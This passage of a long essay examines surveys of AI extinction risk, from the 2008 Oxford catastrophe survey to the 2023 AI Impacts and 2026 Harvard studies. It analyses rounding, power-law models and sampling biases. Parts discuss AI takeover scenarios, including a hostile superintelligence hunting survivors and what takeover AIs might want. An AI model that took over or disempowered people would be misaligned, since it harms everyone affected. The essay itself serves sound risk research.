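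Greenblatt estimates that humanity would survive 75% of takeovers, so at least 19% of all takeovers would kill a billion people and leave survivors. At most 56% of the takeovers that kill a billion people would then end in extinction (25 ÷ 44.3), compared with 100% on the simple reading of the 2008 medians. Greenblatt also counts any extinction within 300 years of the takeover, while the Oxford survey counted extinction only before 2100. Someone with the same views would therefore have had even more reason to give the survey a lower estimate for extinction than for a billion deaths.

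Levin, replying to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong, expects a pattern much closer to the 2008 medians, with probably either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. Levin argues that humans would fight back, and that they would die passively, as a by-product of industry, only if the AIs had disempowered everyone almost instantly.

Another possible explanation is that respondents rounded their answers. In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018) examined a large American survey that asks people for the percentage chance of events such as living to 75 or losing a job. They found few answers that were not multiples of 5, and they suggest treating each answer as a range whose width depends on how much that person tends to round. Someone who rounds to the nearest 5 and writes 5% may believe anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. That person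 could think a billion deaths had a 7% chance and extinction a 3% chance, and write 5% for both, even though they believed most billion-death disasters would leave survivors.

The chance of extinction given a million deaths is just as uncertain. If the 10% stands for anything from 7.5% to 12.5%, that chance could be anywhere from 20% (2.5 ÷ 12.5) to 100% (7.5 ÷ 7.5).

However, the Oxford respondents probably did not round so coarsely. About half of respondents in the American survey gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and Giustinelli and colleagues also found that better-educated people rounded less. The Oxford medians include 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%. Respondents who distinguished a 1% chance from a 0.5% chance for nanotech accidents could have written 4% for extinction by AI if they had thought it less likely than AI killing a billion people.

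A small number of respondents would make an accidental tie more likely. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), a paper on errors in probability judgement, describes this effect for averages. If people answer in multiples of 10%, the average of two answers can only be a multiple of 5%, and the average of three can only be a multiple of 3.33%. With so few possible values, the average for a broad event often equals the average for a narrower event inside it. Such ties become rarer as the group grows, but a larger group does not help medians in the same way. The median of an odd number of answers is always one of those answers, so if everyone answers in multiples of 5%, the median is also a multiple of 5%, however large the group.

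Each person also has more influence in a small group. In the five-person example, if Cara had written 4% instead of 5% for extinction, the extinction median would have been 4% and the tie would have disappeared. Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people responded to their survey.

All of these explanations may be partly right, but rounding and small numbers affected every row of the survey, and only AI has the same median for a billion deaths as for extinction. Rounding and small numbers could have closed a narrow gap between the two medians, but hardly one as wide as the gap for nuclear war, from 10% to 1%. Respondents near the middle of the group therefore likely saw AI as unusually hard to survive once it had killed a billion people.

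AI would still rank above the other sources if its extinction median were somewhat lower. With a median of 3%, the simple calculation would give a 30% chance of extinction after a million deaths and 60% after a billion, compared with 20% and 50% for nanotech weapons. The 100% figure is much more sensitive, since lowering the extinction median by one percentage point would reduce it to 80%.

### Disasters that follow a power law

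Equal chances of a billion deaths and of extinction would be odd for most known kinds of disaster, which become steadily rarer as they get larger. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, Sandberg noted that many disasters have a "fat tail", meaning that the likelihood of a very large one declines only as a power of its size. The largest disaster then accounts for most of the deaths over time. He thought that earthquakes probably had an upper limit because they are local, but that wars and mass killings by governments could in principle kill everyone.

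The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, set out the mathematics, and gave a talk with the same title at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference. If disasters follow a power law, the chance that one has a severity S greater than some level s is:

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

Here the constant k reflects how common the disasters are, and the exponent α determines how quickly the chance falls as severity increases. If α is 1, a disaster ten times as severe is a tenth as likely. Hanson cites an α of about 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks, so huge attacks are extremely rare. For deaths in wars, α is about 0.41, so a war with a thousand times as many deaths is only about 17 times less likely.

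The survey's answers about war are roughly what this formula predicts. If wars break out independently and at a steady rate, a 98% chance of at least one million-death war by 2100 corresponds to an average of 3.9 such wars. Dividing that average by 17 gives 0.23 wars with a billion deaths, or a 21% chance of at least one. The survey's median answer was 30%. The comparison is loose because the survey's figures are for total deaths from all wars, while Hanson's exponent describes individual wars.

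The AI medians decline far more slowly. The chance only halves when the death toll rises a thousandfold, which corresponds to an α of about 0.1.

A power law this flat would explain much of why the estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction are both 5%, because those two thresholds are much closer together than the lower two. A billion deaths is a thousand times a million, but the world's population in 2008, about 6.7 billion, was less than seven times a billion. With an α of 0.1 and a 5% chance of at least a billion deaths, the chance of a disaster severe enough to kill 6.7 billion people is about 4.1%, which a respondent could easily have rounded to 5%.

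This calculation assumes that a disaster severe enough to kill 6.7 billion people really does kill everyone. Hanson calls that a hard cutoff, and contrasts it with a softer one in which people differ in their ability to resist, because some live far away or have better health, more stored wealth or stronger armies. In the softer version, the number of deaths D depends on the disaster's severity S and the total population T:

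1/D = 1/S + 1/T

In this softer version, a disaster whose severity equals the whole population kills only half of it, and killing the last few people takes a vastly more severe one. Hanson assumes that humanity could recover from as few as a hundred survivors living close together. If the median estimates for AI killing a million and a billion people fitted this version, the chance that AI left fewer than a hundred people would be about 0.7%.

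Using a power law based on war deaths, Hanson estimates about a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year with the hard cutoff. With the soft cutoff, he estimates about a one-in-500,000 chance each year that fewer than a hundred people survive. Over the survey's 92 years, these chances come to about 9% and 0.02%. The survey's median answer for extinction by war, 4%, lies between them.

A hostile superintelligence is a plausible candidate for the hard cutoff. A remote island or a well-stocked bunker can protect people from a plague, but it offers much less protection from an intelligent opponent that searches for survivors and can plan around their defences. Greenblatt's argument is about what the AIs want. If they have even a slight wish to keep people alive, some people may survive even though the AIs could easily have killed everyone.

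The exponent for AI is less reliable than the one for war, because there are records of past deaths from war, whereas an α of 0.1 for AI is based only on what a conference audience believed. Hanson warns that even the published exponents hold only within the range of past events, and that researchers dispute whether a power law is the right formula.

Sandberg's point about the largest disasters applies especially to those beliefs. Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, so for the coherent participant, a 5% chance of extinction in a world of 6.7 billion people means 335 million expected deaths. The 5% chance of a smaller AI disaster, with fewer than a billion dead, adds at most 50 million. Extinction therefore accounts for at least 87% of the expected deaths from AI disasters above the survey's lowest threshold. The same calculation for war gives at most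 about 51%, because wars that kill a billion people or more but leave survivors account for so much of the danger.

The type of cutoff also affects how to prepare. When people differ little in their ability to resist a disaster, Hanson sees little point in preparing specifically for near-extinction, because the disaster would almost never leave a population close to the minimum needed for recovery. The best course is to prevent large disasters of that kind. The refuges that some respondents recommended might save humanity from a plague or a nuclear winter, but they would do very little against AI if it is a disaster of that kind.

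## How far the survey can be trusted and how it has been used

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and named several likely biases. Most of the survey's weaknesses probably made the AI figures too high, but the effect of some is unclear. Later writers repeated the figures anyway, and the 5% estimate for extinction may have influenced later estimates of the same risk.

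### Who answered

Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people responded, and the plots in their appendix show no totals. A small sample makes the median less stable, though it does not push it up or down. If 20 respondents were a random sample of people interested in catastrophic risk, the median for all such people would lie, with about 95% confidence, between the sixth-lowest and the sixth-highest answer. With 100 respondents, it would lie between the 40th-lowest and the 40th-highest, usually a much narrower range.

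The respondents were not a random sample, because they had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. In an online discussion of the survey, one side objected that people who think the subject worth a conference probably have unusually high estimates to begin with. The other side replied that most attendees were not AI specialists. They worked on asteroids, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, astrophysics or cost-benefit analysis, and still rated AI as a large part of the danger. This side also argued that the attendees' estimates might be higher because they knew more about such risks, which many people dismiss without thinking about them.

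The reply about specialists rules out AI researchers promoting their own subject as the source of the 5%, but it doesn't rule out general pessimism, which seems to carry over from one risk to another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises a 2022 tournament in which participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. People who came because they worried about plagues or nuclear war would therefore probably give higher estimates for AI than most people would. The argument from knowledge is also weaker for AI than for the other risks, because only one of the 21 talks was about AI.

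According to *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, Steve Rayner told the conference that groups with egalitarian values lean towards catastrophist thinking, while competitive individualists lean away from it. If Rayner was right, respondents with the same information but different values could have produced different median estimates.

The respondents had also spent up to four days together, so their answers may not have been independent. Beard and colleagues explain that pooling opinions improves accuracy when people judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, because their separate errors tend to cancel out. Errors that everyone shares do not cancel, however many people answer. Beard and colleagues note that independence is hard to ensure in surveys completed at conferences, and that even anonymous online answers may not secure it in a close-knit field. It is unclear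 whether this weakness would make the estimates too high or too low, but it means that 50 respondents might provide no more information than a much smaller number of strangers.

### Blank answers and separate questions

If some of the blank answers that Sandberg and Bostrom left out meant zero, putting them back could only lower a median. The size of the change depends on how many there were. Let b be the share of respondents who left a question blank and meant zero. The corrected median is then the answer at this position among the answers that people did write down, counting from the lowest:

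(0.5 − b) / (1 − b)

If 20% of participants left the question blank to mean zero, the corrected median is at the 37.5th percentile of the written answers instead of the 50th. If a third did, it is at the 25th percentile, and if more than half did, it is zero.

Participants who thought superintelligent AI impossible might have skipped the whole AI row, which would have raised all three medians. Those who thought AI could kill many people but never everyone might have skipped only the last question, which would have raised only the extinction median.

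Sandberg and Bostrom also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to judge a danger more likely when a question names it separately than when the question names only a broader category. A person might put the chance of extinction from all new technology at 6%. If asked about each technology separately, the same person might say 5% for AI, 5% for nanotech weapons and 2% for engineered pandemics, which together come to about twice as much.

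Listing AI in its own row probably raised its estimate relative to dangers that had no row, such as climate change. The effect on AI's rank within the table is less clear, because the form split nanotechnology and war across several rows but kept AI in one. If the form had listed AI accidents, AI weapons and AI that escapes human control separately, the estimates might well have added up to more than 5%.

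Another bias on their list is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It could have raised or lowered the estimates for AI. Films about hostile machines are easy to remember, but no AI had ever caused a catastrophe, whereas participants could all name wars and pandemics that had killed millions.

### Probability and concern

Sandberg warned in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* that cognitive biases, "politics and mixing up probability with concern" can affect the answers when people are simply asked for likelihoods. A respondent might write 5% for extinction by AI because they think the danger deserves far more attention, rather than because they think it has a one-in-twenty chance of happening.

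This confusion would probably inflate the extinction estimates most, since extinction is the outcome such an audience fears most. That could help explain why the median estimate for AI was no lower for extinction than for a billion deaths. But concern did not raise every extinction estimate, since respondents gave a natural pandemic only a 0.05% chance of ending the species. If it affected the AI estimates more than the others, that is probably because superintelligence was already one of the audience's main worries.

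Sandberg observed that discussions of risk are often stand-ins for ideological disputes, and that interest groups often hijack government programmes about risk. This is harder to apply to the survey because its respondents had no budget to divide, although some of them researched the dangers they were rating and could benefit if others took those dangers seriously. Sandberg also recalled that practically every disagreement at the conference had involved probability of some kind, which the single median for each question does not show.

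### The missing question about arrival

The survey had no question about whether anyone would build superintelligent AI before 2100. This did not bias the answers, but it makes them very hard to update. A participant who answered 5% because superintelligence seemed far off ought to raise that figure as AI improves. Another who expected superintelligence by 2050, but thought it would probably be safe, has much less reason to change the same answer.

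Beard and colleagues point out that combining a group's medians for the two steps can give a very different result from its median for extinction. An extra question would therefore have helped only if Sandberg and Bostrom had also published each person's answers together.

### A rough check on another row

Researchers have also estimated the risk from engineered pandemics in other ways, which gives some idea of how far off the survey might be. Rowe and Beard describe a 2017 biosecurity paper in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used three approaches. They drew on the Oxford survey's pandemic medians, while acknowledging the survey's weaknesses, as well as earlier risk assessments and simple models based on past attacks and wars.

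The survey's 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic equals a constant risk of about 220 in a million each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's other methods gave these yearly chances of an existential catastrophe:

- 1.4 in a million from terrorism with biological or chemical weapons
- 0.5 in a million from biological warfare
- at most 0.8 in a million from accidents with, or misuse of, research on dangerous pathogens

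Even added together, these come to 2.7 in a million, about 1/80 of the survey's figure. The models are not a reliable standard either, since they include guesses, such as that only one in 10,000 pandemics caused by such research would become an existential catastrophe. The comparison therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the conference audience was too pessimistic about engineered pandemics.

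No similar check was available for AI. Beard and colleagues found in their review that every source on the threat from AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They rated simple opinion surveys "medium" for rigour but "low" for handling uncertainty and for usefulness. Their main complaint was that researchers kept repeating numbers from poorly executed studies even where better estimates existed.

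### How later writers used the figures

Bostrom, who co-authored the survey, wrote in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) that estimates of 10 to 20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the issue. He cited the survey's total of 19% as support in a footnote, but called the survey an "informal poll" and warned that the respondents did not necessarily represent the wider expert community.

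The footnote describes the sample accurately, but the 19% does not quite fit the claim because it covers only extinction, while existential risk also includes permanent disasters that people survive. The footnote's other figure, a 9.5% risk of extinction within a century, comes from the British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change. Rowe and Beard explain that Stern chose this figure to justify a discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits, and that nobody should read it as a forecast. Aird left it out of the database of existential risk estimates for the same reason.

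Later sources also described the respondents in more impressive terms. The conference was open to anyone who registered, and Sandberg and Bostrom called the respondents "participants". Bostrom later called them "mainly academic experts" in his footnote. The Wikipedia article *Global catastrophic risk* describes an informal survey of experts, though it keeps the warning to take the results with a grain of salt.

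The survey had a larger role in a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, *12 Risks with infinite impact*, by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. They estimated the chance of an "infinite impact" from each risk over the next 100 years, meaning that all human life ends or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. Rowe and Beard found the Oxford survey among the sources for the report's estimates on AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, the design of new biological systems. The three estimates treat it very differently:

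| Risk | Extinction median in the 2008 survey | "Infinite impact" in the 2015 report |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 0–10% |
| Nanotechnology | 5% (weapons) | 0.01% |
| Synthetic biology | 2% (engineered pandemics) | 0.01% |

Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI is centred on the survey's 5%. Their estimates are 500 times lower than the survey's for nanotechnology and 200 times lower for synthetic biology, even though an infinite impact includes more outcomes than extinction. They evidently did not rely on the survey where they had another basis for an estimate. The only other source Rowe and Beard list for AI is a blog post that collected people's opinions.

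The survey was also the report's only source for unknown risks, to which Pamlin and Armstrong gave a 0.1% chance of an infinite impact. The Oxford respondents had written in "other risks", but Sandberg and Bostrom published no probability for them. The report was not fully independent of the survey, because the Future of Humanity Institute hosted one of the report's two expert workshops and Sandberg is among the people the report lists.

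The foundation's next report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, received attention for a yearly figure for the risk of human extinction. According to BioEdge's *The end is nigh!*, the report cited suggestions that this risk was 0.1% a year, and perhaps as much as 0.2%. Over the 92 years that the Oxford survey covered, those rates give totals of about 9% and 17%, both below the survey's 19%.

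Reviews and databases then made the survey look like several pieces of evidence. Beard and colleagues listed its risks under separate headings, so it supplied five of the numbered entries in their review. They repeated the original caveats but added the remark about a missing time frame that Aird disputes. Aird's database gives the survey's estimate of total risk a "subjective quality weighting" of 10, compared with 3 for the forecasting site Metaculus and 1 for the other weighted estimates of total risk. A score of 10 is generous for an informal questionnaire, even though the survey pooled the views of many people and most of the other entries came from one author.

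Most of these writers repeated only the survey's estimates for extinction. Bostrom quotes the total for extinction in a footnote. Rowe and Beard give the 5% for extinction in their entry for AI, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the two extinction medians for pandemics. None of them mentions the 10% chance that AI kills a million people or the 5% chance that it kills a billion. Aird lists estimates of less extreme outcomes on a separate sheet from the extinction figures.

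Anyone who knew the survey only through such citations could not have seen that its AI estimates barely fell as the death toll rose. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, Baum (2020) argues that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe it has to be to count, so any estimate of the risk must take severity into account. The Oxford survey had done this in a simple way with its three thresholds.

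### Whether the 5% became an anchor

Seeing a number can pull people's own estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. Critics of the 2022 tournament suggested this might have happened there, because the organisers had shown participants a list of earlier estimates of the risk from AI. One critic quoted the seven figures: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, 0 to 10%, 0.05% and 5%. Four of the seven are 5%, and the critic suspected that the experts had been reluctant to move far from them.

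The 2008 median was very probably on that list. The AI section of Aird's database begins with Toby Ord's estimate of about 10%, the Oxford survey's 5%, a 5% from a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers, and Pamlin and Armstrong's 0 to 10%. These match the second through fifth figures on the tournament's list, in the same order. The list's 0.05% also matches James Fodor's estimate in the database. This isn't proof, but so many figures are unlikely to match by chance.

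If the list shown to participants included the 2008 figure, its seven figures were less independent than they appeared. Pamlin and Armstrong had used the Oxford survey as a source for their range, so two of the seven would come partly or wholly from the same conference. Aird had warned that the estimates in the database were unlikely to be very independent, since many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's.

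However, the list did not fully determine the answers. The tournament's AI experts ended with a median of 3% for extinction by 2100. Its superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, ended at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. The critic attributes this gap to superforecasters being better at resisting an anchor. The list might also have held some estimates down. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated the 10% figures as the pessimists' position and had not wanted to go higher.

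The Oxford respondents had fewer earlier estimates to copy. Their AI median is the earliest AI estimate in Aird's database, though they may have heard others in conversation. There were also well-known estimates of the total risk. Bostrom had suggested in 2002 that the chance of an existential disaster was probably at least 25%, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote the foreword to the conference book, had given civilisation at best a 50% chance of surviving the century. The survey's 19% is lower than both, but these estimates could still have raised it.

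### An experiment with the question format

The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, and found that the form of a question can affect answers far more than any list does. When they asked for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds ("1 in X") and gave different examples of probabilities, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller.

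Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about why the two versions of the question drew different answers. One thought the format itself was responsible, because people mostly see percentages in settings such as elections, where the chances lie between 5% and 95%, and odds in settings such as lotteries, where the chances are tiny. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" may therefore write very different numbers in the two formats. Another reader thought the examples mattered more and proposed testing each change separately. One version would keep percentages but use rare events as examples, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The other would ask for odds but use common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

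The experiment shows that many members of the public had no stable number in mind, but it does not show that the lower answer was closer to what they believed or to the truth. Asking for percentages may push answers up, and asking for odds alongside examples of very rare events may push them down.

The organisers did not run the experiment on experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The critic agreed but replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If a change of format lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 instead of nearly a million, it would still transform the debate about AI risk. The experts may also have formed their existing views by reading the same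 few percentages, which makes those views harder to rely on.

The Oxford audience probably fell between the public and the tournament's experts. Many respondents had thought hard about some catastrophe, but few had studied AI. Sandberg and Bostrom report the answers as percentages and do not reproduce the form, so it is unclear whether the form included any examples. The medians of 0.05% for natural pandemics and 0.03% for nuclear terrorism show that at least half of those who answered these two questions gave figures far below 1%, so the percentage format did not force them to write 5% for AI. Asking for odds might still have drawn lower answers, especially from people who had never considered the risk from AI before that weekend.

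## Surveys that asked only about the worst outcome, 2012 to 2026

The best-known surveys of AI risk after 2008 dropped the questions about a million and a billion deaths and asked only about the worst outcome. Most also defined that outcome more broadly than Sandberg and Bostrom, who had asked about human extinction. Later surveys asked about "existential catastrophe" or grouped extinction with a permanent loss of human power. The median estimate in several of them was still 5%.

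### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 1972, decades before the Oxford survey, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite that poll and report a larger one of their own, which they ran from November 2012 to May 2013.

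The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents had to assume that it would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity "in the long run", from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The question set no date.

| Group | Answers | Mean for "extremely bad" |
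|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% |

The overall 18% is hard to compare with the 5% from Oxford because it is a mean rather than a median, and a few very high answers may have inflated it. The question was also conditional on human-level AI arriving. Someone who gave that a 50% chance, and who expected no catastrophe without it, would have given half as high an answer to the Oxford question.

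The overall average also depends on the mix of respondents. The conference audiences gave 115 of the 170 answers, and their combined mean was about 22%, compared with about 7% for the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors combined. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the respondents from those audiences knew who was asking.

Some people refused on principle, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, who called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, which gave no sign that the majority who had not replied expected human-level AI later than those who had. But three answers are very few, and the comparison covered only arrival dates, not how likely non-respondents thought a catastrophe was.

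### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed machine-learning researchers on a much larger scale. Katja Grace, who leads the work, lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The team writes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, so its respondents are much more representative of AI researchers than a conference audience is.

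Each published round had a question like Müller and Bostrom's, which asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% probability among its possible long-run effects. The worst option is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The definition of the technology is stricter than theirs, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

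The median probability for the worst option was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* misreported the 2016 result, saying that 5% of the experts had predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. A median of 5% means that at least half of them gave such an outcome a chance of 5% or more.

The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports that 738 people took part in the 2022 round. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 participants in the October 2023 round, or 15% of those contacted. Respondents in 2023 also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the main version, they estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would lead to this. The second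 version gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added a 100-year limit to the main version.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
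| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers cluster, and Grace and her co-authors call them mostly consistent, but the second and third rows are in the wrong order. Anyone who dies because people lost control of an advanced AI has also died because of AI advances, so the narrower event cannot be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 round, with about 150 answers to each version, had produced the same two medians.

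Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The answers probably differed because a named mechanism makes a disaster easier to picture, and the separate rows of the Oxford form may have raised its estimates in the same way. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, objecting that the survey dwelt on extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He may be right that the questions were too vague, but the version that came closest to naming a mechanism drew the highest answers. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers thought existential risk was a concern, and that at least one survey should find out.

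The question format also affected the answers. The mean was 9% when respondents divided 100% among outcomes that included "extremely bad", and 16.2% when a separate question asked only about extinction or disempowerment. If anything, the first figure should be higher, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad a category and respondents were asked to assume that the technology will exist. This would not apply to a respondent who expected weaker AI to cause the disaster. Having to leave room for good outcomes probably lowered the answers.

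A limit of 100 years, by contrast, lowered the mean by less than two points and did not change the median. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger falls within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

Missing answers were a much smaller problem in these surveys than in the Oxford one. On average, 96% of the people who saw a standard question answered it, and 95% of those who began the survey reached its last page. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still be 5% if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", which gave people who feared AI no special reason to accept. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so the figure was not produced by people already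 worried about AI.

These researchers' answers still varied too much for a single number to summarize them well. The middle half of the answers to the main extinction question spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents put the chance at 19% or more.

### Newer rounds

The 2023 answers are now three years old, and a successor has been slow to appear. AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that those from the 2024 round were on their way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report from early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey.

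Other recent surveys measured attitudes. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both, as someone who puts the risk at 5% easily could.

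*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions and samples differ too much to establish a trend, and neither result can be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

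### Two surveys of safety specialists

Two surveys published in 2021 questioned people who worked on AI safety or governance, and these respondents gave much higher estimates. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, ran one of them that May. He sent two questions to about 117 people at six organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied.

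Both questions asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been", and neither set a time limit. One asked about this happening because of humanity "not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. The other asked about it happening because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", and the median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

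This wording does not require anyone to die. One respondent could not tell whether it covered a wonderful future that could have been even better, or only the destruction of the world, and gave a number between the estimates for those two readings. Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth of the galaxies humanity could reach. Readers pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe requires the loss of most of humanity's potential.

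Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed a broader group of specialists in August 2020. Of the 135 researchers they approached, 75 responded. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* counted extinction, and any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential of intelligent life from Earth, as an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe was "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One of the organisers confirmed in a discussion of the survey that this definition combined the dangers of too much AI and too little, so an asteroid impact that a better AI would have prevented might count.

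Such a broad question should have drawn higher answers than Bensinger's, since it also covered deliberate misuse. The researchers who ran the two surveys publicly discussed why it had not. One reason was that MIRI staff made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, compared with one of 43 in the other, and their mean answer to Bensinger's second question was 80%. But leaving out both MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer still gives a median of 26%.

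The answer forms also differed. Bensinger let people write any number. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which Bensinger thought might make low answers seem normal. But Bensinger's survey followed an online argument in which he had defended high estimates, and this may have influenced some respondents. One of the other survey's organisers added that a future "less than it could have been" sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", even if the two phrases mean roughly the same. With 44 answers, chance may also have contributed to the difference.

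Bensinger also suspected that pessimists avoid giving numbers in public for fear of sounding like cranks. That might explain why his respondents gave higher estimates than most named individuals had, but not why their estimates were higher than those in other surveys that published no names, including the Oxford one.

### The audience at a Harvard book talk

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the main AI Impacts question to a very different group. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Of these, 89 filled in the same form before and after the event. They chose from seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and were told to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention".

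Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. Kestin and Soares calculated a mean of 50.5% using the midpoint of each band. The researchers in the 2023 survey had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Self-selection is the most obvious reason for the gap, given the book's title. Kestin and Soares also point to the added assumption, the bands and the more than two years that had passed. AI had advanced a great deal in that time, and had become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade before forecasters expected. The assumption could matter a lot to someone who expects governments to step in. The bands probably matter less, since someone whose estimate was 5% had an obvious box to tick.

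The Harvard study also helps show how much the talks at Oxford might have influenced the answers, which the Oxford survey left open. Hearing Soares and a moderator's counterarguments raised the mean estimate by about six points and moved the median into the 60–80% band, though 61% of people stayed in the band they had chosen beforehand. People who knew little about the subject moved up by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. Some of the rise may reflect pressure to agree with Soares, who co-wrote the study.

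The audience's estimates therefore differed from those of AI researchers by 34 points before anyone spoke, and the event added six. If Oxford was similar, its results depended more on who attended than on what they heard. But the Oxford delegates came for a programme on comets, plagues and nuclear weapons, with one talk on AI, and their median was 5%. A general interest in catastrophes evidently selects for fear of AI far less strongly than attending a book talk on that subject does.

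### Why the recurring 5% is not replication

A result is replicated when a second study measures the same thing and gets the same answer. The surveys with a median of 5% measured different things:

| Survey | Outcome | Assumes human-level AI? | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2008 | Extinction by superintelligent AI | No | Before 2100 | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Extremely bad long-run impact, such as extinction | Yes | No limit | 5% |
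| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | No | No limit | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | No | 100 years | 5% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | No | 50 years | 5% |

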